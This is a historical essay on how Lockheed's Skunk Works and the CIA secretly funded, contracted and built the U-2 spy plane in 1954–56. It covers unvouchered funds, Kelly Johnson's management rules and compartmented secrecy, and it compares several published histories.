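# Secret crash projects run by private contractors in the early Cold War: the U-2, CORONA and the A-12

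## Why secret aircraft work went to a private company, 1943 to 1954

Private companies secretly built the U-2, CORONA and the A-12 for American reconnaissance during the Cold War. The U-2 was a spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, the A-12 was its much faster successor, and CORONA was the first photographic spy satellite. The chief contractor was the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation of Burbank, California. The main sponsor, which funded and protected the work, was the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), working with the US Air Force. All three were crash projects, meaning that their sponsors gave them priority, money and freedom from normal procedure so that they would finish far sooner than usual. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the first, the U-2, on 24 November 1954.

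### What the United States could not see

By 1949 the Soviet Union had sealed its borders and secured its telephone and telegraph lines, and conventional espionage produced very little. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's history of its spy planes, lists what American intelligence could not see: bombers, ballistic missiles, submarines, nuclear weapons plants and most of the air defence system. The best photographs of the Soviet interior were still those the German air force had taken during the Second World War, and they covered only territory west of the Urals. American intelligence officers also questioned German prisoners and scientists returning from Soviet captivity, but that source would soon run out.

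That left overhead reconnaissance, which meant photographing another country from aircraft and, later, from satellites. US Air Force and Navy crews flew along the Soviet borders and sometimes went inland, once as far as Igarka in Siberia, 450 miles inside Soviet territory. At first the Soviet government only protested. Then on 8 April 1950 Soviet fighters shot down a US Navy patrol plane over the Baltic, and over the next two and a half years they destroyed others near Vladivostok and over northern Japan.

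Meanwhile, American ignorance of Soviet forces became more dangerous. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years before American experts had expected one, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953. A new Soviet jet bomber, which Western officers called the Bison, appeared over Moscow at the May Day show of 1954. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, warned that a surprise attack might destroy 85 per cent of the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear strike force. The United States knew even less about Soviet missiles. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that a British plane photographed the missile test range at Kapustin Yar in 1953 and barely escaped, but the U-2 historian Chris Pocock, in notes that Richelson (2013) published in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*, calls this story mythology. In 1954 the CIA asked the Air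 Force to fly over the range, but it refused.

### Lockheed's closed shop

Lockheed had done secret work quickly before. During the war its chief designer, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, set up a small, closed development shop to build the P-80 Shooting Star, one of the first American jet fighters. The shop was formally named Advanced Development Projects but was better known as the Skunk Works, after the "Skonk Works", a factory in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*.

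The sources disagree on when Lockheed's Skunk Works began. Pedlow and Welzenbach give 1945. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog and a weak source, dates Johnson's secret design work to 1943. *Unlimited Horizons* (Merlin, 2015), NASA's history of the U-2, also puts the founding during the war, so the earlier date seems more likely. Johnson kept his engineers and draughtsmen within 50 feet of the assembly floor, so that a mechanic with a part that did not fit could fetch the person who had drawn it, and they could solve the problem in hours.

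Dean (2026), in *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things*, describes the Skunk Works before 1954 as an experimental shop that made prototypes. Johnson put together a new team of about 25 engineers for the U-2, which Dean describes as a second version of the Skunk Works. The U-2 was also the first project for which Lockheed let him run full production.

### A design nobody had asked for

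The idea of a high-altitude spy plane came from inside the Air Force. Richard Leghorn, who had commanded a reconnaissance group in Europe, argued from 1946 that the United States should photograph a possible enemy before any war began, and that flying high would keep the plane safe. The best Soviet fighter of the early 1950s struggled to reach 45,000 feet. In 1951 Leghorn worked out a stripped-down version of a British bomber, the Canberra, with long wings and a single pilot, which he expected to reach 63,000 feet or more. But the office that approved reconnaissance designs wanted every plane to be fit for combat. It asked for armour plate and a stronger frame, and the resulting aircraft could climb no higher than 64,000 feet.

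The Air Force tried again in 1953, when Major John Seaberg, an engineer at its development centre in Ohio, wrote a requirement for a one-man plane that could take photographs from 70,000 feet, 1,500 nautical miles from base. His command sent it to two smaller manufacturers, Bell and Fairchild, and asked a third, Martin, to adapt a bomber it already built. The command deliberately passed over the big firms, reasoning that a small company would take more trouble over a small order.

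Lockheed found out about the competition anyway. That autumn Jack Carter, who had just retired from the Air Force and joined Lockheed's staff, visited an old colleague at the Pentagon, who told him about it and said the Air Force was going about it the wrong way. Carter wrote to a Lockheed vice-president who had been a senior civilian in the same Air Force planning office. Merlin gives a vaguer version in which someone at the Pentagon tipped off Johnson. In both accounts, the company's initiative depended on friends inside the government. Carter forecast that a plane flying at 65,000 to 70,000 feet could avoid nearly all Soviet defences "until about 1960", and concluded that Lockheed would have to develop it much faster than normal for it to be of any use. His forecast was good, as the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

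Johnson's answer was the CL-282, in effect a glider with a jet engine. At 70,000 feet the air is so thin that a jet engine gives about 6 per cent of its sea-level thrust, so the aircraft had to be as light as possible, with long, narrow wings that make little drag. He used the fuselage of the XF-104, a fighter Lockheed was already building, so that he could reuse its tooling, and gave it wings 70 feet across. He left out the landing gear, so the plane would take off from a wheeled cart and land on its belly. He designed the frame to bear only 2.5 times the force of gravity, while the military specification called for 5.33. The aircraft would weigh 13,768 pounds at take-off, including the camera.

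| Design | Engines | Greatest altitude (feet) | Air Force decision, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Model 294 (modified B-57 bomber) | two | 64,000 | accepted as a stopgap |
| Fairchild M-195 | one | 67,200 | passed over |
| Bell Model 67 (X-16) | two | 69,500 | contract for 28 aircraft |
| Lockheed CL-282 | one | just over 70,000 | rejected |

Johnson submitted the design in March 1954 and described it to senior Pentagon officials in April. He noted that the civilians were interested but the generals were not. General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, walked out halfway through a briefing. According to one of the briefers, LeMay said he could put cameras in his own bombers and had no interest in a plane without wheels or guns. The rejection letter of 7 June gave three reasons: the CL-282 had a single engine, it was too unusual, and the Air Force had already committed itself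 to Martin's plane.

Some of the Air Force's objections to Johnson's design were reasonable. Seaberg's engineers doubted his choice of engine, the untried General Electric J73, and disliked the plane's lack of landing gear. The U-2 that Lockheed built had wheels and a different engine, the Pratt & Whitney J57. The engineers were probably wrong to want a second engine. Allen Donovan, an aeronautical engineer on an Air Force advisory panel, pointed out that a twin-engined plane that lost one engine over the Soviet Union would sink to about 34,000 feet, where fighters would certainly shoot it down. The second engine would therefore add weight without saving the pilot if the other failed.

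### Land's panel

Trevor Gardner, the Air Force Secretary's special assistant for research and development, still believed in the CL-282, and in May 1954 he and two colleagues showed it to Philip Strong of the CIA's scientific intelligence office. Strong took it to Richard Bissell, who had joined the CIA that January as special assistant to its director. Bissell, an economist who had taught at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and helped run the Marshall Plan, was busy with the plot to overthrow the government of Guatemala. He told Strong to find some good scientists to advise on it, then forgot about the proposal.

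On 27 March 1954 Eisenhower told his science advisers that he feared a surprise attack and asked for their help. James Killian, the president of MIT, recruited 42 scientists for what became the Technological Capabilities Panel and split them into groups on offence, defence and intelligence. He gave the intelligence group to Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera and founder of Polaroid. Land liked small committees, and his had six members. In mid-August he went to Washington to arrange for the intelligence services to brief the group. During the briefings the members questioned generals and admirals, and they were worried by how many of their questions the officers could not answer.

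Strong showed Land the drawing of the CL-282 that summer. Land telephoned James Baker, a Harvard astronomer and lens designer on his panel, and said, "Jim, I think I have the plane you are after." Through September and October the group worked the design into a complete system of aircraft, camera, film and engine. Johnson and specialists from Eastman Kodak, Pratt & Whitney and the optical firm Perkin-Elmer came to some of the meetings. By the end of October the panel had a full programme and needed somebody to run it.

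### A civilian agency and an unarmed plane

Land wanted the CIA to run the overflights, mainly because of the risk of war. A military aircraft deep inside Soviet airspace might look like the start of an attack, whereas the CL-282 was so light and plainly unarmed that the Russians would take less offence if they identified it. In a letter of 5 November, Land also told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that overflight was the right kind of work for a modern CIA, which ought to insist on being the first to try new scientific means of gathering intelligence. Land thought safe flights might be possible for only a few years before Soviet radar and missiles caught up, and Johnson had promised to fly the CL-282 by August 1955, while Bell's plane was not due until the spring of 1956.

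Dulles did not want the job. The Church Committee, the Senate body that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, recorded his reputation across the government as the "quintessential case officer", a man who ran agents. People who knew him said he thought a plane designed for an Air Force requirement belonged to the Air Force, and Land had the impression that Dulles found overflights not quite fair play. Most of this comes from interviews that CIA historians held some thirty years later, and Pedlow and Welzenbach admit that they found few details of his exact attitude. He objected to the CIA flying the missions, not to overflights as such, since he had asked the Air Force to take the lead on Kapustin Yar.

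Land's panel could go over his head because it worked for the President. Early in November, Land and Killian presented the plan to Eisenhower, who asked hard questions and then approved it. Killian recalled in his memoirs that Eisenhower's one condition was that the work proceed "in an unconventional way", free of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and rivalry among the services. In 1955, when the Air Force hoped to take over the finished planes, Eisenhower gave his other reason. Dean quotes him as saying that if uniformed Americans flew over Russia, it would legally be an act of war, and "I don't want any part of it."

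Using a civilian pilot made an overflight easier for Washington to deny and could limit how angrily Moscow felt obliged to react, but the flight was still an overflight. The historian Cargill Hall, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, defines an overflight as a flight by a government aircraft across another state's territory in peacetime, on the order of its own head of state and without the other state's permission. That covers a CIA plane as well as an Air Force plane. To make the flights more deniable, Dulles proposed crews with no official standing, Poles or other foreigners where possible, and aircraft without markings that would clearly identify their origin. He set out these proposals in the memorandum he gave Eisenhower, the CIA's *Reconnaissance* (1954).

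### The approval of November 1954

By mid-November the Air Force had come to support the project, partly because it knew Eisenhower's view. On 17 November Gardner telephoned Johnson and asked him to come to Washington. Lockheed already had more civil and military work than it could easily staff, and its managers told Johnson "to not commit to any program during the visit" and to come back with the information. On 19 November, at lunch with Dulles, Land and the Air Force Secretary, Johnson learned that the government wanted his plane. He wrote in his log that Gardner was "essentially" drafting him, and that he might have to take leave from Lockheed to do the work.

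Pedlow and Welzenbach doubt that Johnson needed to be drafted, and think he used Gardner's words to persuade his employers. He flew home that evening and spoke to Robert Gross and Hall Hibbard, who according to Dean were the only two people at Lockheed he was cleared to tell. He said the company had to take the job, and that secrecy required him to run all of it in the Skunk Works. They agreed the same night. Lockheed had pressed this design on the government in March but was hesitating by November, and Johnson, its chief designer, talked it into going ahead.

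The formal steps took two days. On 23 November the Intelligence Advisory Committee (1954), made up of the heads of the American intelligence services, reported "serious gaps" in American knowledge of Soviet ability to launch a nuclear attack, and called aerial photography the most practicable way to narrow those gaps. On 24 November Dulles and the Secretaries of State and Defense met the President. The State Department's *Organization of U.S. Intelligence* notes that the President alone made the decision on overflights. Dulles's memorandum was more cautious than Land's panel, proposing to start with a modified Canberra and describing a new 70,000-foot aircraft as the follow-on.

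Colonel Andrew Goodpaster's one-page record of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1954), covers only the new planes. It records that Eisenhower approved thirty aircraft at a cost of about $35 million. Allen Dulles warned that the CIA could not pay the whole sum without drawing attention, so Defense agreed to try to pay a substantial part. His brother, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, expected that the flights might cause difficulties but thought "we could live through them". Eisenhower told the group to get the equipment, but to come back for one last look at the plans before anyone flew.

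The government had always bought its aircraft from private firms, and every design in the competition came from one, but this time it handed over more of the work. In overhead reconnaissance, the CIA had until then only advised the Air Force on camera balloons, and it had nobody to supervise the building of an aircraft as the Air Force did. The CIA's *Proposal* (1955), which Bissell's new office used in January to start the project, records Lockheed's offer to take "full responsibility" for design, construction, secret testing and maintenance in the field. This was a strong reason to choose Lockheed, because the CIA wanted the plane quickly and wanted few people to know about it.

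### Five layers of secrecy

A secret programme can hide up to five things, and if one is exposed, the rest can stay hidden. It can also hide something from one group while sharing it with another.

- Existence: that there is a programme at all. Early in 1955 an Air Force office invited manufacturers to offer a plane so like the CL-282 that Johnson was furious. As Dean tells it, the office had no idea that Lockheed was already building one for the CIA.
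- Purpose: what the programme is for. Nobody could hide the launch of a satellite, so the government called the CORONA satellites Discoverer and presented them as scientific research. A false but plausible explanation of this kind is a cover story. The Eisenhower Library holds a summary of the CORONA cover plan, with a proposed press release, from November 1958.
- Sponsor: who is paying. Suppliers of parts for the U-2 signed contracts with invented firms such as the C&J Manufacturing Company, and Merlin writes that only a senior executive at each supplier knew who the customer was.
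- Design: what the thing looks like and how it works. Before Lockheed sent a drawing to an outside machine shop, it removed whatever would show the shape of the aircraft.
- Product: what the programme yields, in this case photographs. The British government knew about the U-2 and had at first agreed to host it. After Britain joined the invasion of Suez in 1956, Washington stopped giving London the plane's pictures of the Middle East, according to Pocock's notes in Richelson.

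## Contract, money and management of the U-2, 1954 to 1955

Two days after Eisenhower approved the new plane, Allen Dulles put Richard Bissell in charge of it and handed him a packet of documents, saying that the programme was too secret for him to explain. When Bissell asked on 2 December who would pay for it, Dulles replied, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach, "That wasn't even mentioned. You'll have to work that out."

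The next afternoon Bissell went to the Pentagon with Herbert Miller, a CIA specialist in nuclear intelligence who became the project's executive officer. Trevor Gardner and the Air Force officers there assumed the CIA would handle security and talked mostly about how to get engines. When Bissell asked who would pay Lockheed for the airframes, everyone silently looked at him. He said he would see what he could do. This account comes largely from Bissell, whom CIA historians interviewed thirty years later, but it fits the outcome. Although the Defense Department had promised to try to share the cost, the CIA provided the cash, and the Air Force contributed engines, officers and support.

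### Money without receipts

When an American government department buys something, it normally has to invite competing bids and keep vouchers, records that let an auditor trace each payment. Either step could have exposed the U-2, because an invitation to bid would have shown other manufacturers what the government wanted, and the vouchers would have linked Lockheed to the CIA.

The Central Intelligence Agency Act, Public Law 110 of 20 June 1949, lets the CIA's director spend money for confidential purposes on his own signed certificate instead of a voucher. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that no other federal employee could commit these "unvouchered funds". Outsiders cannot attribute the payments to the government. The CIA can pick a company without competitive bidding, so fewer firms hear of the project, and the company can then buy its own materials without going through public procurement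 each time. Lockheed already knew the procedure because it had modified several aircraft for the CIA's covert use.

At a lunch on 19 November, the participants had agreed that the money would have to pass through the CIA's unvouchered channels even if the Air Force supplied it. In the end it came from the Contingency Reserve Fund, which the CIA director could use for covert activities with the approval of the President and the Director of the Budget. In mid-December Eisenhower authorised Dulles to take $35 million from it. Dean notes that paying a contractor this way was legal, although it escaped even congressional oversight.

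A CIA memorandum of late 1955, probably by Bissell, warned that the agency must either budget for the project's direct costs in the 1957 fiscal year or begin handing it over to the Air Force at once. It called getting the money from the Budget Bureau and Congress an "ugly task" and proposed that the CIA and the Air Force make the request together. It also predicted that the equipment, overseas bases and operational support would cost more than the direct operations for which the CIA had budgeted. The $35 million was therefore only part of what the U-2 cost the government.

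### Letter, cheque and contract

Lockheed started work on the U-2 before it had a contract. Johnson began assembling his engineers on 29 November, five days after the approval, and had to take them off other Lockheed projects without telling their supervisors why. On 9 December he finished a 23-page report for the CIA, in which he promised a first flight by 2 August 1955 and four aircraft by 1 December. The basic design was frozen a day later, according to Dean, although Lockheed still had no contract of any kind.

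The CIA signed a letter contract under the code name OARFISH on 22 December. This short agreement let the company start work and run up costs before the two sides had settled the detailed terms, which took another ten weeks.

The Air Force normally bought aircraft using technical specifications, which set out in detail how to build them. The CIA instead offered Lockheed performance specifications, which set out what the plane must do, such as its required altitude and payload, and left the method to the builder. Johnson agreed that this would save a great deal of money. According to Merlin, the original U-2 specification was 35 pages long, and Johnson's team used the military standards as a guide without following them strictly. That freedom let the U-2 keep the light frame of the CL-282.

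Lockheed asked the CIA for $26 million for twenty airframes, a two-seat trainer and spare parts, with the Air Force to supply the engines. In May 1954 it had asked the Air Force for $28 million for twenty aircraft with engines. Lawrence Houston, the CIA's general counsel, said he could find only $22.5 million, because he needed the rest of the $35 million for cameras and life-support equipment. Land's panel had estimated $22 million for the whole programme, from organisation to deployment, which was less than the CIA now expected to spend on airframes alone. The panel's twenty-month schedule was much more accurate, as the first flight over the Soviet Union took place in July 1956, in the twentieth month after Eisenhower's approval.

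Houston and Lockheed agreed on a fixed price with a review clause. Under an ordinary fixed-price contract, the company bears any cost overrun, which is a serious risk when nobody has built such a plane before. The clause let the two sides check three-quarters of the way through whether costs were heading above $22.5 million. This protected Lockheed against ruin and gave the CIA warning of an overrun before all the money was spent.

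Meanwhile Lockheed needed cash. On 21 February 1955, twelve weeks after Johnson's team started work, Bissell wrote a cheque and posted it to Johnson's home. The text of the CIA history gives the amount as $1,256,000, about 6 per cent of the agreed price; Richelson rounds it to $1.25 million. Sending the cheque to a private house kept it out of Lockheed's mailroom and presumably away from clerks who might have wondered about it. Merlin writes that Lockheed handled the project's finances through a special account outside its normal channels.

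The formal contract, number SP-1913, followed on 2 March 1955. It called for delivery of the first U-2 in July 1955 and the last in November 1956. Lockheed delivered the first aircraft to the Nevada test site on 25 July. The aircraft made its first planned flight on 4 August, 253 days after Eisenhower approved the project and two days after the date Johnson had promised.

### What the planes cost

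The review at three-quarters never took place, because Lockheed was running under budget. The two sides fixed the final price only in the spring of 1958, nearly two years after U-2s began flying over the Soviet Union. Lockheed's costs for the twenty aircraft came to $17,025,542, and the government allowed a profit of $1,952,055, about 11.5 per cent of costs. The total of $18,977,597, or about $949,000 a plane, was roughly $3.5 million (16 per cent) below the $22.5 million limit.

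The price of $949,000 per plane did not include the engines, which the Air Force supplied, or the cameras and pilots' equipment, which the CIA bought separately. It was still a bargain, because the $22.5 million contract Lockheed had agreed to also excluded these items.

Accounts of the leftover money differ. Dean puts it at $4 million to $5 million by the time a prototype was flying, and writes that Johnson used it, with spare parts, to give the government five extra planes. The Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024), an essay on Johnson's methods, reports that he returned $2 million and built six extra planes from spares. Pedlow and Welzenbach's figures, which are exact to the dollar, are the safest guide to the price, but the number of free planes is less certain.

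### Engines from other orders

The project's most valuable hidden subsidy was its Pratt & Whitney J57 engines. The Air Force was already buying J57s in quantity for its B-52 bombers, KC-135 tankers, F-100 fighters and RB-57 reconnaissance planes. A separate contract for a small batch would have raised the question of which aircraft they were for. The Air Force instead turned over some of the engines it had on order, so Pratt & Whitney's order book did not reveal a new plane.

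The J57 engines supplied for Lockheed's plane were unavailable for other aircraft, a loss that the CIA's contract with Lockheed did not show. In October 1954 officers at the Air Force's development centre in Ohio warned that giving J57s to Lockheed would leave too few for Bell's X-16, the twin-engined design the Air Force had chosen. They may have exaggerated, since they were arguing for their own project.

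The CIA gave the camera contract to the Hycon Manufacturing Company of Pasadena, which hired Perkin-Elmer for new lenses and other changes. Perkin-Elmer hired James Baker, who had sat on Land's panel. Baker set up a small firm, Spica, on 31 January 1955 to keep this work separate from his duties at Harvard and on government advisory bodies. A modern ethics office would probably still object, but Baker already knew what the camera was for, and competitive bidding would have meant telling several lens makers.

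### Bissell's office

Bissell ran the project, which the CIA code-named AQUATONE, from an office called the Project Staff. The office became the Development Projects Staff in April 1958. He gave it its own people for contracts, finance, supplies, communications, security and administration, so it never needed to ask another part of the CIA for help. Its money was also separate from the agency's regular accounts. Bissell could commit up to $100,000 on his own authority and needed the director's approval for more.

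The CIA blacked out these staff and money figures, and even references to unvouchered funds, in the copy of Pedlow and Welzenbach that it released in 2011. The copy it released in 2013 restored most of them, but four lines on covert funding stayed secret, as Chris Pocock points out in the notes Richelson published. In a further release in 2017, the CIA named George Kucera as the contracting officer but still left out the finance officer's name.

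In April 1955 Bissell's staff drew up a plan of how many people the project would need once the planes were in service:

| Place | CIA | Air Force | Contract employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington headquarters | 18 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Nevada test base | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Three foreign bases (each) | 16 | 34 | 52 | 102 |
| Whole project | 92 | 109 | 156 | 357 |

Contract employees were the largest group, at 44 per cent. They included the pilots, five Lockheed mechanics and support staff for each aircraft, and people from other firms who looked after equipment such as the cameras. The CIA supplied only about a quarter. The plan leaves out the workers who built the planes and many Air Force people who helped the project alongside their other duties, such as Strategic Air Command's weather forecasters. Johnson's design and development staff grew from 25 to 81, and Merlin writes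 that Lockheed's two U-2 plants employed only 600 people in total at peak production. The headquarters staff was 25, which Pocock says would be 125 today.

Bissell formally answered to Dulles but dealt more with Dulles's deputy, General Charles Cabell, who had spent much of his career in Air Force intelligence and often went to White House meetings on the U-2 in Dulles's place. The Project Staff had its own communications office and cable traffic with Lockheed. According to Dean, Bissell read every cable and only he could pass one on, and these were the only cables in the CIA that did not go automatically to the director's office. This kept the contents from CIA staff with high security clearances but no part in the project. It also meant that Dulles, who was responsible for the U-2, saw only the cables Bissell chose to show him.

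Johnson had one point of contact, Bissell, who could answer most questions in a single telephone call, and he sent monthly progress reports of about five pages. Bissell said that an Air Force report would have been an inch thick, and that every design change would have needed approval from Wright Field, a couple of laboratories, and the budget and regulations offices. Johnson was loud and quick-tempered and Bissell was stiff and reserved, but Bissell admired how quickly Johnson could take a shortcut without endangering the pilot.

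The CIA and the Air Force took much longer to agree on the division of work than to settle the contract. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force's chief of staff, argued with Dulles from March 1955 for control of the finished planes, until Eisenhower ruled against him. Twining and Dulles signed an agreement on 3 August 1955, the day before the first planned flight. The Air Force selected and trained the pilots, the CIA kept security and contracting, and Lockheed alone built and tested the plane. Bissell's deputy was an Air Force colonel, Osmund Ritland, and Bissell later said that the Air Force held "49 percent of the common stock". Lockheed had built and delivered the plane before the CIA and the Air Force finished agreeing on their roles, which was possible only because Johnson took his instructions from Bissell.

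### Johnson's rules

Ben Rich, a young heat specialist who later succeeded Johnson, joined the project in December 1954. He recalled that a senior engineer gave him a copy of Johnson's ten basic rules and told him, "For as long as you work here, this is your gospel." Johnson later wrote the longer list of fourteen rules that made the Skunk Works famous among managers. Merlin prints it in full. The list below shortens the rules and gives a judgement on what each one mainly helps.

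| | Rule | Mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager has almost complete control and reports to a division president or higher | speed |
| 2 | Customer and contractor each have a small, strong project office | speed |
| 3 | Restrict the number of people to 10 to 25 per cent of normal | speed and secrecy |
| 4 | Keep drawings simple and easy to change | speed |
| 5 | Require few reports, but record important work thoroughly | speed |
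| 6 | Review costs every month, with a forecast to the end of the job | cost |
| 7 | Let the contractor find good bids from its own suppliers | speed and cost |
| 8 | Leave more basic inspection to suppliers, and do not repeat it | speed |
| 9 | Let the contractor test its own aircraft in flight | speed and design skill |
| 10 | Agree the specification before the contract, and list the military standards the plane will not meet | speed |
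| 11 | Pay on time, so that the contractor need not keep borrowing | speed |
| 12 | Customer and contractor trust each other and talk every day | speed |
| 13 | Strictly control outsiders' access to the project and its people | secrecy and speed |
| 14 | Reward good work by pay that does not depend on how many people someone supervises | small teams |

Several of these rules match what Johnson did on the U-2. He insisted that the CIA pay in regular instalments so that he would not have to "go running to the bank to carry the government", and this demand became rule 11 almost word for word. The five-page reports fit rule 5, and the performance specifications fit rule 10. But Johnson wrote the fourteen rules after the U-2 had succeeded, so they are partly his explanation of that success. The Good Science Project reduces them to three principles: one person makes the daily decisions, the team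 stays tiny, and the shop works only for customers who trust it.

Only rules 3 and 13 have much to do with secrecy, and the comment printed beside rule 13 gives a different reason for keeping outsiders away. It describes controlled access as "a cost avoidance measure", worth having even on a programme with no security requirement. Visitors ask questions, request changes and want reports, and keeping them out saves the time needed to deal with them.

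Johnson was lax with documents by a security officer's standards. He refused to stamp drawings "secret" because he thought the stamp would only make a thief want them. When a programme ended, he mostly destroyed its papers. Dean writes that when Air Force auditors asked him years later where the files were, he said he had destroyed them, and he had no record of the destruction. This is hard to reconcile with the second half of rule 5. It also left the government with little beyond its own files to check how a private company had spent public money.

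### The X-17

Early in 1955, an Air Force request for a plane called the X-17 infuriated Johnson. He thought it "a dead-ringer for our original presentation" and believed that the office behind it had copied his design. He telephoned Bissell on a Sunday, then flew to Washington to show him and Gardner the document. In his project log he described their reaction as "stark horror". The Air Force soon withdrew the request.

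The officers who wrote the request had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong. The U-2 was in a compartment, meaning that only people on a closed list could know about it, whatever other clearances they held, and these officers were not on the list. Dean rightly calls their ignorance a good sign for secrecy, but the danger it created for the project mattered more. If Johnson was right about where the request came from, it was showing his competitors the main features of his design. It could also have led the Air Force to pay a second company to build much the same aircraft.

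Lockheed caught the mistake only because it received a copy. If the office had written only to smaller firms, as the Air Force had done in 1953, Bissell might have learned of the X-17 much later. To stop it, he needed help from inside the Air Force, where Gardner had the necessary clearance and rank. Bissell's small office could keep a secret from the rest of the government, but it could not easily tell when another part of the government was about to duplicate or expose its work.

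### Whether secrecy made the project fast

Pedlow and Welzenbach think, with good reason, that covert funding sped up the work. Bissell could choose Lockheed without a competition, and Lockheed could buy parts without one. The Air Force offices that would normally have reviewed each change did not know about the plane, so they could not ask for a review. Officials who did find out about a new aircraft tended to want a say in it, as the long quarrel between Dulles and Twining showed.

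Secrecy also took time. Johnson had to recruit engineers without telling them what the work was, and the CIA's security office had to use invented firms and other precautions at the suppliers to keep large numbers of contracts from being traced to the agency. Pedlow and Welzenbach call keeping the U-2 and its successors secret "a time-consuming and costly undertaking". Secrecy probably saved more time than it took, because one review by Wright Field could have taken weeks. But a sponsor determined to avoid reviews could have saved the same time without secrecy.

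Johnson had worked as fast before for an ordinary military customer. The Army Air Forces ordered the XP-80, the prototype of his wartime jet fighter, on 8 June 1943, and the general in charge promised him a letter of intent by half past one that afternoon. According to the Good Science Project, Johnson and 22 other engineers delivered the plane in 143 days, with only six people from the military involved. It first flew on 8 January 1944, 214 days after the order, compared with 253 for the U-2. The XP-80 shows that Johnson could work this quickly without the CIA and its unvouchered money, but not that he could have done so in public, because it was also a secret project, built in a closed shop during the war.

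Both projects had a small team and a customer who made decisions quickly. The Air Force moved more slowly with Bell. It approved the X-16 in May 1954 but did not sign the contract until September, and Bell then expected to take 18 months to finish a prototype. Lockheed had its letter contract four weeks after Eisenhower's approval and flew its plane seven months after that. Bell had a harder job, with two engines and an entirely new airframe, so the customer's speed cannot explain the whole difference. Still, Bell's engineers were not to blame for the four months between the Air Force's approval and the contract.

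Lockheed also saved time by using existing technology. The J57 engine was already in mass production. Baker wanted to design a new camera but expected it to take almost a year, so he spent a few weeks improving the lenses of the K-38, a standard Air Force camera, to have one ready for the plane in mid-1955. The airframe began as a version of the F-104 fighter. Dick Heppe, who worked under Johnson, called the U-2 "sort of a nothing, technically", and meant it as praise for Johnson's judgment about what he could leave unchanged.

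The U-2 took less from the F-104 than Pedlow and Welzenbach suggest. They write that only the wings and tail were unique and that Lockheed made the rest with the fighter's tooling. Pocock doubts this, because the change to the J57 engine alone would have altered the outer shape of the rear fuselage. Merlin's account supports Pocock, since the U-2 that Lockheed built was larger than the CL-282 and had a blunter nose and a different tail. The engine and the camera are therefore better evidence than the fuselage that using existing parts saved time.

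A CIA electronics officer who was leaving the agency, probably in 1957, wrote a memorandum for the director about why the U-2 project had worked when most technical intelligence had not. He credited the "unity and freedom of the command" and the close links between the people who built the system, those who operated it and those who used the results. He was arguing for a new CIA office on the same pattern, so he naturally praised the parts he wanted to copy. He did not mention secrecy as a reason, and since every department he criticised was secret too, it could hardly explain why only the U-2 project had done well.

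The A-12 had the same sponsor, designer and secret funding as the U-2, but it needed a titanium airframe and a new engine, and it first flew about a year late and went far over budget. The U-2's quick start therefore owed more to a stock engine, an adapted camera and a customer who could approve requests by telephone than to secrecy.

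## Building and testing the U-2 out of sight, 1955 to 1956

On 29 April 1955 Bissell signed an agreement with the Air Force and the Navy, which was then also interested in the plane, that gave the CIA primary responsibility for all the project's security. The CIA's Office of Security had to decide which employees of each contractor needed clearances and how to protect the factories. But Lockheed had already been working for five months, and Johnson had set most of the rules inside his own shop.

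### Inside Building 82

Johnson took engineers from other jobs and at first told them almost as little as he told their supervisors. As Dean describes it, he called five key people to his office, said the new programme was more secret than anything they had worked on, and asked them to commit eighteen months to it. He told them he had sold the CIA a high-altitude reconnaissance plane only after all five had agreed. Anyone who refused would have returned to his old job knowing that a secret programme existed, but not its purpose, sponsor or design.

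The team worked in Building 82, an assembly building beside the runway at Burbank, and Johnson ordered its windows painted black. Ben Rich later wrote that when the staff opened the hangar doors for air, birds flew in, dived at the drawing boards and stunned themselves against the glass.

When Rich joined as an engineer, Dick Boehme gave him Johnson's rules and showed him a picture of the whole plane. Rich recalled Boehme calling it "the U-2", but the Air Force did not choose that name until July 1955, so Rich was not remembering the exact words. Many workers in the shop knew less. Dean writes that they might know they were building a wing for a high-altitude plane, but not what the plane was for. Johnson could hardly have hidden more from them, because his method depended on mechanics and engineers solving problems together beside the aircraft. The mechanics could do this work without knowing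 that the plane would fly over the Soviet Union.

Johnson disliked "secret" stamps, locked drawers and even locked doors. He thought a document was safest when it looked like any other dull report. This was sensible protection against a curious clerk but not against a spy who knew what he was looking for, and without a stamp an honest employee might not realise that he should not leave a paper lying about. Johnson could take these risks because few people could get into the building.

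For secrecy, the CIA also always called the aircraft "articles" and the pilots "drivers", so an intercepted message that used these words would not show what kind of programme they belonged to. The first U-2 was Article 341. Pedlow and Welzenbach explain that the CIA used different labels in its cables, KWEXTRA for a plane and KWGLITTER for a pilot, each followed by two digits. The digits for the planes had no connection with the factory's article numbers, so a person who obtained both a cable and a Lockheed record could not match them.

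Even the name U-2 was chosen to hide the plane's purpose. In July 1955 an Air Force colonel pointed out that the plane needed an official designation, and he went through the handbook with Lieutenant Colonel Leo Geary, who handled the Defense Department's support for the project. They could not call it a bomber, a fighter or a transport, and a reconnaissance label would have revealed what it was for, so they classed it as a utility aircraft, a category that then contained only a U-1 and a U-3.

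### Where "need to know" came from

The concept of "need-to-know" was at least a decade older than the U-2, although Dean writes that it was "born on these early CIA black programs". The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, used it. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge, wrote in his memoirs that his rule was for each man to know everything he needed for his own job and nothing else. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thousands of people ran machinery that enriched uranium without learning what it was for. Dean's claim is odder because he himself calls the U-2 the most secret defence programme since the Manhattan Project.

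The Skunk Works applied the rule more loosely than Groves did. Groves had to keep large numbers of people at several sites apart, whereas Johnson had a few dozen engineers in one building and wanted them to talk to each other. According to Dean, Johnson relied mostly on trust for security within the team, keeping the group small and making the stakes clear instead of setting up an elaborate security apparatus.

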